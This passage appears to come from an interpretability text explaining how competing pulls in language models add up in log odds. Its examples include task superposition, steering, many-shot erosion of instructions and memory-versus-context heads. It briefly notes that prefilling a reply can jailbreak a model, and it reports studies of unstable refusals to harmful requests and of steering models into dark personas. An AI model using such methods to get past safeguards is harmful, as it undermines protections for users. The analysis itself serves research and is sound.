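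There are also doubts about how far superposition explains real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it "a hypothesis, not an established fact" in these models. Much of the evidence comes from neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Some representations do not behave like sums of directions.

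Interference also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behavior on one prompt to explaining the model as a whole.

Even if superposition is common, it shows only that one activation can hold several tendencies. A network could store directions for both the command and the apology without ever activating both on the same prompt.

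### Several tasks in one prompt

Evidence that models use this capacity comes from prompts that demonstrate several tasks at once. Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt and measured how much probability the model gave to each task's answer. They use the term *task superposition* for a model's ability to perform several in-context tasks at the same time.

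One prompt contained examples of adding two numbers, with the sum written in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. There were 20 examples of each kind in random order, followed by "91 + 83". Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11 to the four correct ways of writing 174, a total of 0.98.

The experimenters tested Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks, with 100 prompts per set. In every set, each model gave a non-negligible median probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The models divided probability unevenly among the tasks, even though every task had the same number of examples.

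| Tasks mixed in the prompt | How the models divided probability |
|---|---|
| Add two numbers and answer in digits, English, French or Spanish | Llama-3 favored digits, Qwen-1.5 favored English, and GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| Name a country's capital, name its continent, or capitalize its name | GPT-3.5 strongly favored the capital |
| Copy the first of two items, copy the second, or add them | All three models gave little probability to unrelated outputs |
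| Give a word's first or last letter, in upper or lower case | All three gave almost no probability to the last-letter answers and much more to unrelated outputs |

The models might have learned this from training text that mixes tasks. To check whether such text is necessary, Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters from scratch. Each task was to return the character at a certain position in an eight-character string, and each training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of returning the second character with examples of returning the sixth. With equal numbers of each, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%, and when the proportions of examples changed, the probabilities followed. A second model, trained on tasks that each added a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly.

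One way to understand these results is that the model weighs each task by how likely it is given the prompt:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Xiong and colleagues describe this formula as an oversimplification, but it explains why training on single tasks could be enough. After one example, the task may still be ambiguous, so a model predicts well by dividing probability among the candidate tasks.

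The evidence comes mainly from output probabilities. When a model gives the second and sixth characters 50% each, both must have high logits, so support for both answers is present at the last layer. This does not show that the model kept two separate pulls through the earlier layers, because a single blended state could raise both logits. The prompts also didn't tell the model to reject either task, whereas the help desk's instructions forbid the command. After the first token, the model tends to continue with only one task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse".

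### Mixtures inside the network

The same researchers examined the activations of Llama-3 8B. For each task, they averaged the activation at the last prompt token over 100 prompts, each containing 60 examples of that task. They did this at every layer and kept the average that worked best when inserted into a prompt with no examples. This average is the *task vector*. When a prompt mixed examples of two tasks, its task vector fell roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, at a point that depended on the proportion of examples from each task. The researchers plotted the vectors on two axes chosen to separate the tasks, so the plot may not show other differences between mixed and single-task prompts.

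They then inserted a blend of two task vectors directly:

$$V = \lambda V_1 + (1 - \lambda) V_2$$

The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, so a blended activation alone can produce task superposition. But the model also gave irrelevant outputs more probability than it did with a real mixed prompt, and the split between the tasks followed λ less closely, so the blend is only part of the explanation.

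Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks in superposition. In their construction, separate attention heads carry out every task on every example in parallel. For each example, the network scores a task 1 if its result matches the example's answer and 0 if it doesn't. A task's average score is its share of the examples, and the network weights the tasks' answers to the final question by these shares. If 12 of 20 examples match the first task and 8 match the second, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist for the network, but not that training would find them.

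Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a more exact description of the mixture. They trained small transformers on data such as sequences of rolls from biased dice, where the "task" is to work out which die produced the sequence. At certain layers, the activation was approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

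Here μ<sub>t</sub> is the average activation at that position, θ<sub>k</sub> is the vector for die *k*, and ν depends on the latest roll. The weights β sum to one and approximate the probability of each die given the rolls so far. Suppose that die A shows a six half the time, die B shows a six a quarter of the time, and both dice are equally likely at first. After two sixes, the probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the activation should contain 0.8θ<sub>A</sub> + 0.2θ<sub>B</sub>.

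The task vectors in this example are differences from the average, so with only two equally common tasks, θ<sub>B</sub> = −θ<sub>A</sub> and the mixture reduces to 0.6θ<sub>A</sub>. A researcher can still recover 0.8 and 0.2 because the weights must sum to one. But the weights measure only each task's share, so two strong pulls could have the same weights as two weak ones.

As the sequences grew longer, the weights moved toward the correct task, so the mixture lasted only while the evidence was ambiguous. This description held for tasks the transformers had seen in training. For new tasks, they relied on directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors, and the description failed for sequences containing hidden strings of nested brackets. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pretrained, instruction-tuned model, where the weights for different personas changed as evidence accumulated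 in the prompt.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how each example in a prompt contributes to the *function vector*, the combined output of a set of attention heads that represents the task at the last token. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B. To isolate one example's contribution, they blocked the last token from attending to the other examples. A weighted sum of these contributions closely matched the function vector for the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the sum to prompts without examples reproduced most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

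The attention weights depended on what else was in the prompt. Some prompts contained ambiguous examples, such as ones that fit both a task that changes letters and a task that copies its input. The heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, especially when the examples could also attend to one another. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, this left less weight for the ambiguous examples, so their contributions were already weaker when they reached the residual stream at the last token. If rival instructions work the same way, one could be partly suppressed before it reaches that point. But every example in these prompts was consistent with the correct task, so the experiment did not test incompatible demands.

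### How separate components add up to a fact

Factual questions show more clearly that a losing response can still receive support. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They calculated how much each component added directly to the logits of possible answers, and split each attention head's contribution by the words it came from.

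*Subject heads* used "Colosseum" to raise the logits of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. *Relation heads* used "country" to raise the logits of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject was. *Mixed heads* did both, and the MLPs also raised the logits of many countries. Italy got the highest logit because all four components raised it. For example, if the subject heads add 2 to both Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to both Italy and Spain, Italy gets a total of 4, while Rome and Spain get 2 each.

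The researchers illustrate the principle with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed offset subtracts 1.5. The total is above zero only when the number passes both tests, although neither component can solve the problem alone.

Subject heads also contributed when their answer was irrelevant. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still gave significant support to "basketball", which fits the definition of an outweighed pull. Chughtai and colleagues describe such heads as misfiring. Wrong answers related to the subject or the relation often ranked high among the model's outputs, as expected under this account.

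The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten. The support for basketball also appears to be a by-product of a simple mechanism, since the prompt contains no request for a sport. In the help-desk case, by contrast, the user explicitly asks for the response that the instructions forbid.

### Strategies that compete and share parts

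So far, each tendency has had its own direction or component. Two strategies can also share some parts, which makes it harder to remove one and leave the other intact. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, observed this in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for rivals cooperating and competing at the same time.

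The model was given two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a third character from the same class as one of the first two. It could find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label, or it could pick whichever of the two labels it had learned in training for the third character. Both strategies gave the right answer during training. To tell them apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in test prompts, so that copying gave the swapped label and using the learned label gave the original one.

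Copying dominated early in training, but memory gradually replaced it. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. They competed for the first layer, whose heads had to attend to the previous token for copying and to the current token for memory. They shared the second layer, which selected a label and copied it to the output in both cases. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the network's behavior after the initial learning phase stayed nearly the same.

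The shared layer also helped copying develop. A network trained on data that only copying could solve learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers supplied the second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. Singh and colleagues reproduced the overall pattern with a simple loss function:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\|a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a \otimes d\|^2$$

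The vectors *a* and *d* stand for the parts used only by copying and only by memory, and *b* and *c* are the shared parts. The starred vectors are the values each strategy needs, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The last term penalizes having both *a* and *d*, so the strategies compete. The constant μ makes memory the better solution in the long run, but *d* has more entries than *a* and takes longer to learn. In simulations, copying therefore appeared first and then faded. According to the equation, copying should last if it works as well as memory, and it did last when the matching character in the prompt was an exact copy of the one to be labeled.

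This competition took place over training, so it does not show that both strategies were active on the same prompt. At one point the network gave the copied label on about half of the swapped prompts. That could mean the two strategies were closely matched on every prompt, or that each clearly won on half of them. The shared layer also makes this harder to test by intervention. Removing the second layer would disable both strategies, and a researcher who saw only that copying had stopped might wrongly conclude that the layer served copying alone.

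## How summed pulls produce all-or-nothing behavior

The help-desk model either gives the command or apologizes, and a small change to the prompt can turn one reply into the other. Two pulls that change smoothly and stay active throughout can produce this sudden change in behavior, so the change alone doesn't show that something inside the network switched just as abruptly.

### From a sum to a probability

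Suppose the first word must be either "Use", which begins the command, or "I", which begins the apology. If their logits are *z*<sub>C</sub> and *z*<sub>A</sub>, softmax gives

$$P(\text{command}) = \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_C}+e^{z_A}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_C - z_A)}} = \sigma(z_C - z_A)$$

The S-shaped function σ is called the *sigmoid*. Rearranging the equation gives the *log odds* of the two replies:

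$$\log\frac{P(\text{command})}{P(\text{apology})} = z_C - z_A$$

This also holds when the model chooses from its whole vocabulary, because the two probabilities share a denominator that cancels. Each logit is a sum of the components' contributions, so the log odds are a sum too. Components that favor the command add to this sum, and those that favor the apology subtract from it.

A net pull of +1 gives the command a probability of 73%, as before, and a net pull of −1 gives it 27%. If every contribution were three times as large, the net pulls would be +3 and −3, and the probabilities would be 95% and 5%.

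| Pull toward command | Pull toward apology | Probability of command | Same, with both pulls tripled | Likeliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 99.8% | Command |
| 4 | 3 | 73% | 95% | Command |
| 4 | 3.96 | 51% | 53% | Command |
| 4 | 4.04 | 49% | 47% | Apology |
| 4 | 5 | 27% | 5% | Apology |
| 4 | 6 | 12% | 0.2% | Apology |

The pull toward the command is 4 in every row. The model still goes from almost always giving the command to almost never giving it, because the opposing pull comes to outweigh that 4.

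The addition is exact only at the last step, and only if we leave out the final rescaling. In earlier layers, one pull can change how strongly a component contributes to the other. Such interactions affect the log odds, but we can't tell from the log odds whether any took place.

### Near ties that look like firm choices

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of one third has the same effect as tripling the pulls. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*. A preference of 51% to 49% then produces the same choice every time, so a researcher who sees a hundred identical replies cannot tell whether the preference was 51% or 99.9%.

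Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, looked for unstable refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model then labeled the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The label varied across the 20 replies for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. When Larsen varied only the seed, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

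Greedy decoding should give the same reply each time. Larsen attributes the remaining changes partly to labeling errors and probably also to rounding differences in the hardware. If rounding can reverse a refusal, the margin between the two pulls must have been tiny at some token, even if both were strong.

One close choice can also decide the rest of a reply. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a direction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favors common words. On three grade-school math problems, the model left out a quantity it needed. When the experimenters reduced this direction to 65% of its strength, a single word changed, and the model then included the missing quantity and reached the correct answer. In one problem, the model followed "There are 4 friends" with "invited" instead of a comma, and then counted the birthday host as well. The new word had ranked second or third before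 the intervention, so the better solution already had some support in the model. These three illustrative problems do not show how often such a change helps.

### How written words lock in a reply

The model's own words influence what it writes next. A reply that begins "I'm sorry" usually continues as an apology, and each word of the apology strengthens the pull toward finishing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each word adds 1 to the net pull in its direction. Two runs start from identical activations, with a net pull of 0.04 toward the command. In one run, the model by chance writes three words of the command, which raises the net pull to 3.04 and the probability of continuing with the command to 95%. In the other, it writes three words of the apology, and the probability of the command falls to 5%. The runs look like firm and opposite decisions, even though both started from the same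 state.

This feedback helps explain why dictating the first words of a reply can jailbreak a model, and why a model showing task superposition usually continues with one task after the first token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports single tokens that suddenly moved GPT-3.5 from low to high confidence in a final answer. The effect can be reversed, since Claude 3.5 Haiku could still refuse after starting its answer about the bomb.

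In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the feedback by having models keep a running total as new numbers arrived each turn. They replaced each model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were affected at least as much, but recent models that reason before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes.

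Interventions should have the most effect before one reply becomes nearly certain. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises 95% only to 98%. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that a model was easier to steer at tokens where it was more uncertain. They studied this as possible evidence that models represent the different continuations they might produce. Some of the correlation could also arise because the sigmoid is steepest at 50%.

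Early commitment may also be detectable in longer reasoning. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict wrong answers from the token probabilities in a model's written reasoning. For some combinations of model and test, the opening of the text predicted errors better than the whole text did, and the researchers call the most informative length the *commitment point*. For others, the whole text worked best, which suggests that uncertainty lasted to the end. The results matched the predictions of this two-part scheme in 20 of 23 combinations. But the commitment point is based on a classifier's performance across many texts, so it does not show when any one run settled.

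Asking the model about its choice afterwards does not solve this problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as proof that the model had already made it. For example, a model in a guessing game may name the number it supposedly had in mind. But the question added tokens and changed the activations that produce the answer, so the model may not have settled on a number until it was asked.

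### A Bayesian model of the tipping point

The pulls in these examples are invented numbers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how two real influences combine: examples in the prompt and steering. They treat a model's behavior as a belief about which of two concepts applies. One concept, *c*, is a particular persona, and the other, *c′*, is anything else. For a prompt *x*, Bayes' rule gives

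$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the *prior*, the model's preference before it reads the examples. The second is the evidence the examples provide.

If every example fits the persona, an ideal reasoner's evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the *n*th example adds an amount proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. The total is then approximately

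$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Steering enters through the prior. If the log odds depend linearly on how far the activation extends along the persona's direction, adding *m* copies of that direction shifts them by a fixed amount, *am*, whatever the examples are. The full model is

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

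where *b* is the prior without steering. The persona becomes the likelier of the two when the right side reaches zero. For a persona that starts out unlikely, this happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For easy arithmetic, let *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds without steering are then √*N* − 4. The persona's probability is 12% after 4 examples, 27% after 9, 50% after 16, 73% after 25 and 88% after 36. Steering with *m* = 1 moves the tipping point from 16 examples to 9, and steering with *m* = −1 moves it to 25. At 12 examples, steering with *m* = 1 would change which answer is likelier.

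The main experiments used five personas that chat models rarely adopt. Three were based on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, one on moral nihilism, and one on the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona's dataset contained 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fit the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model that always answered "Yes" would match the persona only half the time.

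The researchers gave the models between 0 and 128 examples answered in character, and steered the models with a difference-in-means vector at one layer. At each setting, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted the equation's four parameters separately for each model and dataset, and tested the equation on steering strengths left out of the fit.

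| Model | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with observed tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. In further tests, it was 0.87 for traits that models readily express and 0.96 for a task with scrambled sentiment labels. The equation stopped working when steering was very strong, and behavior drifted toward chance even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

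These results support describing average behavior as addition in log odds. The steering also shows that a direction at one layer can influence the answer. But the fit can't establish whether the usual assistant persona stays at full strength and is outweighed as examples accumulate, or fades away. The equation contains only the difference between the two concepts, so it would look the same in both cases.

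Averaging could also hide abrupt changes. If each sequence of examples had its own abrupt threshold, and those thresholds differed, the average over 100 sequences could still be a smooth S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages better than the raw data, so that fit does not establish that the change is gradual on any one prompt.

### An instruction against a repeated example

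The same reasoning suggests that as examples contradicting an instruction accumulate, compliance should hold for a while and then collapse. The instruction's pull stays roughly fixed, while each contrary example adds to the opposing pull.

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this conflict in 13 models. In one condition, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation then contains between 1 and 50 prewritten turns in which the assistant answers "EU" instead. The user then asks a new question, and the model generates its own answer. The study used 16 instructions, some requiring a fixed phrase and others a full reply, such as a translation, code or an answer in a certain persona. Each model answered 35 sets of questions for every condition and number of turns, at temperature 0.

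Average compliance with the fixed-phrase instructions ranged from 1% to 99% across models. Four of the 13 models had fallen to 50% or less after one contrary turn, and nine had done so by the third. Average compliance with the instructions that called for full replies ranged from 4% to 70% and declined more gradually.

| Model | Average compliance, fixed phrase | Turns until compliance fell to 50% or less | Average compliance, full reply | Turns until compliance fell to 50% or less |
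|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never within 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Models also kept following the instruction for longer when it agreed with their training. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the required phrase was true or friendly, such as "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful". When the two phrases were swapped and it had to write the false or unfriendly one, it complied 6% of the time. In the Bayesian model, this would be a difference in the prior, which changes how many contrary examples it takes to switch the behavior. Camassa and Shiller did not fit that model to their results, so the match is only qualitative.

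Full replies resisted the pattern better, possibly because they require the model to engage with the question or because they vary from turn to turn. Follow-up tests on three models pointed to variety. When the model had to classify each question with a single word, it was about as easy to sway as with a fixed phrase. When it had to write a few sentences on a set topic and ignore the question, it was at least as resistant as in the other full-reply conditions.

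Camassa and Shiller suggest that attention heads specialized in copying repeated text may dominate the output and suppress other computations. If so, these heads would suppress the instruction's pull rather than just outweigh it. But Camassa and Shiller observed only the models' outputs, and their results are also consistent with fifty identical answers adding a larger opposing pull than fifty varied ones.

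Reasoning before answering raised Hermes-4 70B's compliance with fixed-phrase instructions from 2% to 68%. In one of the remaining failures, after eight contrary turns, the model reasoned that its answer should be "USA" but still followed the pattern and wrote "EU".

Asking models to predict how they would resolve a conflict also changed what they did. When the experimenters asked for a prediction before the final question, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

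### Evidence for thresholds inside the network

A network could still contain real switches, and transformers have parts that could produce them. The nonlinear function in an MLP can output almost nothing until its input reaches a certain strength. Attention heads set their attention weights with a softmax, so if a head splits its attention between two instructions whose scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring one gets about 95% of the weight and the other about 5%. The lower-scoring instruction would then contribute little to the last token, and its pull might never form there.

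An experiment could distinguish such a switch from simple addition by strengthening the apology in small steps and separately measuring the pull toward the command at one layer. That measurement would stay near 4 as the reply changed if the pulls simply added, but would drop sharply near the tipping point if there were a threshold.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for a different kind of abruptness. The study draws on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly makes it available to many processes at once, an event called *ignition*. Rahbar asked whether information in language models becomes readable just as suddenly from one layer to the next. The method trains a linear probe at every layer ℓ and fits its accuracy with

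$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here *y*<sub>min</sub> and *y*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest accuracies on the curve, and ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the layer where accuracy is halfway between them. The *Ignition Index* is the steepness, β. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% of its range over about 4.39/β layers.

The study covered 12 models in five families. GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 are ordinary transformers, Huginn-3.5B is a transformer that repeats the same block, and Mamba is a *state-space model*, which processes text without attention. The average index was 130.0 for the ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba. Huginn scored 111.0 across its depth and 234.8 across its repeated passes. When Rahbar shuffled the labels for 11 of the models, the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real information in the activations.

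The exact values are hard to interpret, however. If depth is counted in layers, as in the definition, an index of 130 corresponds to a transition about 0.03 layers wide, and Mamba's 68.7 to one about 0.06 layers wide. Both are too narrow to resolve with one measurement per layer. Also, 23% of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300. Excluding them lowered the averages to 77.2 and 36.4, though the gap between the families remained. The study did not confirm three of its four advance predictions, including the prediction that clearer input would produce steeper transitions.

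The probes also detect grammar, types of names and sentence structure rather than rival behaviors. A property can become readable within one layer without displacing anything else, and Rahbar did not intervene to test whether the network used what the probes found. The index measures how abruptly information becomes readable across layers, whereas a threshold between pulls would show up as their relative strength changes. Experiments on user pressure are more relevant because they track the layer at which a model's preference switches from one answer to another.

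A small exploratory study posted on a research forum examined instruction violations more directly by following 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 14 with an instruction never to use contractions and 12 about safety. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. The experimenter classified 20 of these breaks as abrupt, and they happened most often around turn 10. Activations from two of the model's 80 layers predicted whether a dialogue would end in a violation with 85.7% accuracy.

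With so few dialogues and so many layers to choose from, that accuracy could be partly luck. The study recorded activations only every five turns, so a change spread over several turns could look like a jump. It also included no interventions. An abrupt break in the text could come from an internal switch or from feedback, because the first contraction the model writes becomes an example for the rest of the conversation.

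## Stored knowledge against the text of the prompt

Researchers have mapped the circuits involved in factual conflicts more closely than those involved in any other conflict in language models. In the standard example, a prompt states "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. Warsaw, which the model learned in training, is the *stored answer*, and London is the *stated answer*. Both are short names that could fill the same place in the reply, so researchers can follow their logits through the network.

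Early studies found attention heads that seemed to specialize in either the stored answer or the answer given in the prompt. Later work showed that these roles change with the model and the wording. The most detailed recent experiment suggests that a statement in the prompt can largely prevent the pull toward the stored answer from forming.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others. On the resulting 62,992 prompts, Pythia-1.4B gave the stored answer 43% of the time and the stated answer 26%. They then calculated how much each attention head added directly to each answer's logit. Heads that favor the stored answer are *memory heads*, and heads that favor the stated answer are *context heads*.

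Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of stated answers to 86% on the full set of prompts (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and lowered the share of stored answers to 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect as well as removing its original contribution. If the head normally adds 2 to Warsaw's lead over London, deleting the head reduces that lead by 2, while multiplying its output by −0.7 reduces the lead by 3.4 and makes the head favor London. The result shows that one head can control the answer, but that head may not carry the whole pull toward the stored answer.

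Strengthening the same head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%, and the head promoted mostly geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same changes on other kinds of facts, such as which company makes a product, both the stored answers and the answers stated in the prompt became rarer.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tracked the stored and stated answers through the layers. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the stored answer is Apple and the stated answer is Google. GPT-2 Small ranked the stated answer above the stored one in 96% of 10,000 cases. At the last token, the logits of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, with the stated answer's logit higher after the fifth layer. The two answers seem to coexist, with the stored one outweighed.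 But the logits of unrelated words may have risen too, so the rise alone does not show a growing pull toward Apple.

Two heads accounted for about 70% of the direct contributions that favored the stored answer over the one stated in the prompt. Both attended mainly to the stated answer, "Google" in the example, and lowered its logit instead of raising the stored answer's. Strengthening this suppression by multiplying the last token's attention to the stated answer by five in these two heads raised the share of stored answers from 4% to 50%.

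*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three stages, based on experiments with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. First, MLPs in the early layers add information about the country and the stated city at those words' positions. Attention then carries the question to the last token. In later layers, attention heads bring in the competing answers.

They tested this by blocking the last token's attention to different parts of the prompt. On prompts where GPT-2 XL gave the stored answer, blocking attention to the stated city made the stored answer more likely, as would be expected if the stated answer was outweighed but still active. This result is an average over prompts, so the stated answer may have been active on only some of them.

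Jin and colleagues proposed that memory heads and context heads "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity". This describes a division of labor among heads, not a winner-take-all process. Separate heads could bring both answers to the last token in the same forward pass, and Jin and colleagues place the conflict where the heads' contributions merge. Across eight models, disabling heads that worked against the desired source raised the average share of stored answers from 50% to 94%. Disabling other heads raised the share of answers stated in the prompt from 50% to 89%.

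### Heads that change roles

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the iPhone experiments and added a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found that GPT-2 Small had stored the fact for only 5,179 of its 10,000 original prompts. After they corrected this, the main findings held for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B.

In Llama, only one head strongly favored the stated answer, while many heads each slightly favored the stored answer. Disabling that one head, or amplifying the two heads that most favored the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer. Llama may use more heads to choose between the answers, or the logit lens may miss where the competition happens.

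Changing the wording of the prompt affected GPT-2 Small as much as changing its heads. The model gave the stored answer 50% of the time when the prompt asked "What company developed iPhone?" and 5% of the time when it repeated the sentence, although the two sets of facts were not identical. Amplifying the two heads on these questions cut answers that matched the one stated in the prompt from 2,171 to 175. Stored answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and on the other 1,403 prompts the model preferred another word. This supports the finding that these heads mainly suppress the stated answer.

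Some of the original prompts may not have tested recall. Many required a model to name the company that made a product when the product's name already included the company's, as in "Nintendo DS Lite", so the model could find the correct answer in the prompt.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, examined whether a head keeps its role when a false claim becomes more persuasive. They gave Gemma-2b either a single sentence stating a false capital or a coherent passage supporting it, and measured each head's influence by disabling it. The table gives the probability changes they reported for the four context heads that ranked highest on the single-sentence prompts.

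| Layer and head | Stated answer, sentence | Stated answer, passage | Stored answer, sentence | Stored answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

With the passage in the prompt, the effects of two of the four heads changed sign, turning them from context heads into memory heads. This is probably because a head's output depends on the residual stream it reads, which the passage changes. Researchers therefore can't treat activity in a known memory head as evidence that the stored answer still influences the output. They have to measure the head's effect again on each kind of prompt.

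Interventions on several heads can also counteract one another. With the persuasive passages, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03. When Li and colleagues disabled the most useful head, it rose to 0.12. Disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it to only 0.14. To avoid this interference, they ran the model twice, saving the chosen heads' outputs from the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This almost completely reversed the preference for the stated answer, even with persuasive passages. The model could therefore still recall the fact despite the passages, although the stored answer may have had little influence on its output before the intervention.

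### How a statement can switch off recall

The best evidence for suppression comes from models that accept both text and images. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, 2026) gave such models a false statement in text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The prompt then either named the tower or showed a picture of it, and asked where it was. The dataset paired celebrities, buildings and artworks with 37,970 false statements. For each of seven models, the researchers kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact when the prompt contained no false statement.

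Models generally gave the stored answer more often for pictures than for names. The table shows this for the three models and three kinds of fact that the researchers later used to study the models' internals.

| Share of stored answers | Country of a building | Artist of a work | Occupation of a celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% by name, 83% by picture | 6% by name, 37% by picture | 10% by name, 25% by picture |
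| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% by name, 35% by picture | 4% by name, 52% by picture | 26% by name, 61% by picture |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% by name, 99% by picture | 26% by name, 75% by picture | 49% by name, 77% by picture |

They chose these facts because the gaps were largest for them. For birth years, most models showed little or no gap, and the larger Gemma-3-27B gave the stored artist slightly more often for names than for pictures.

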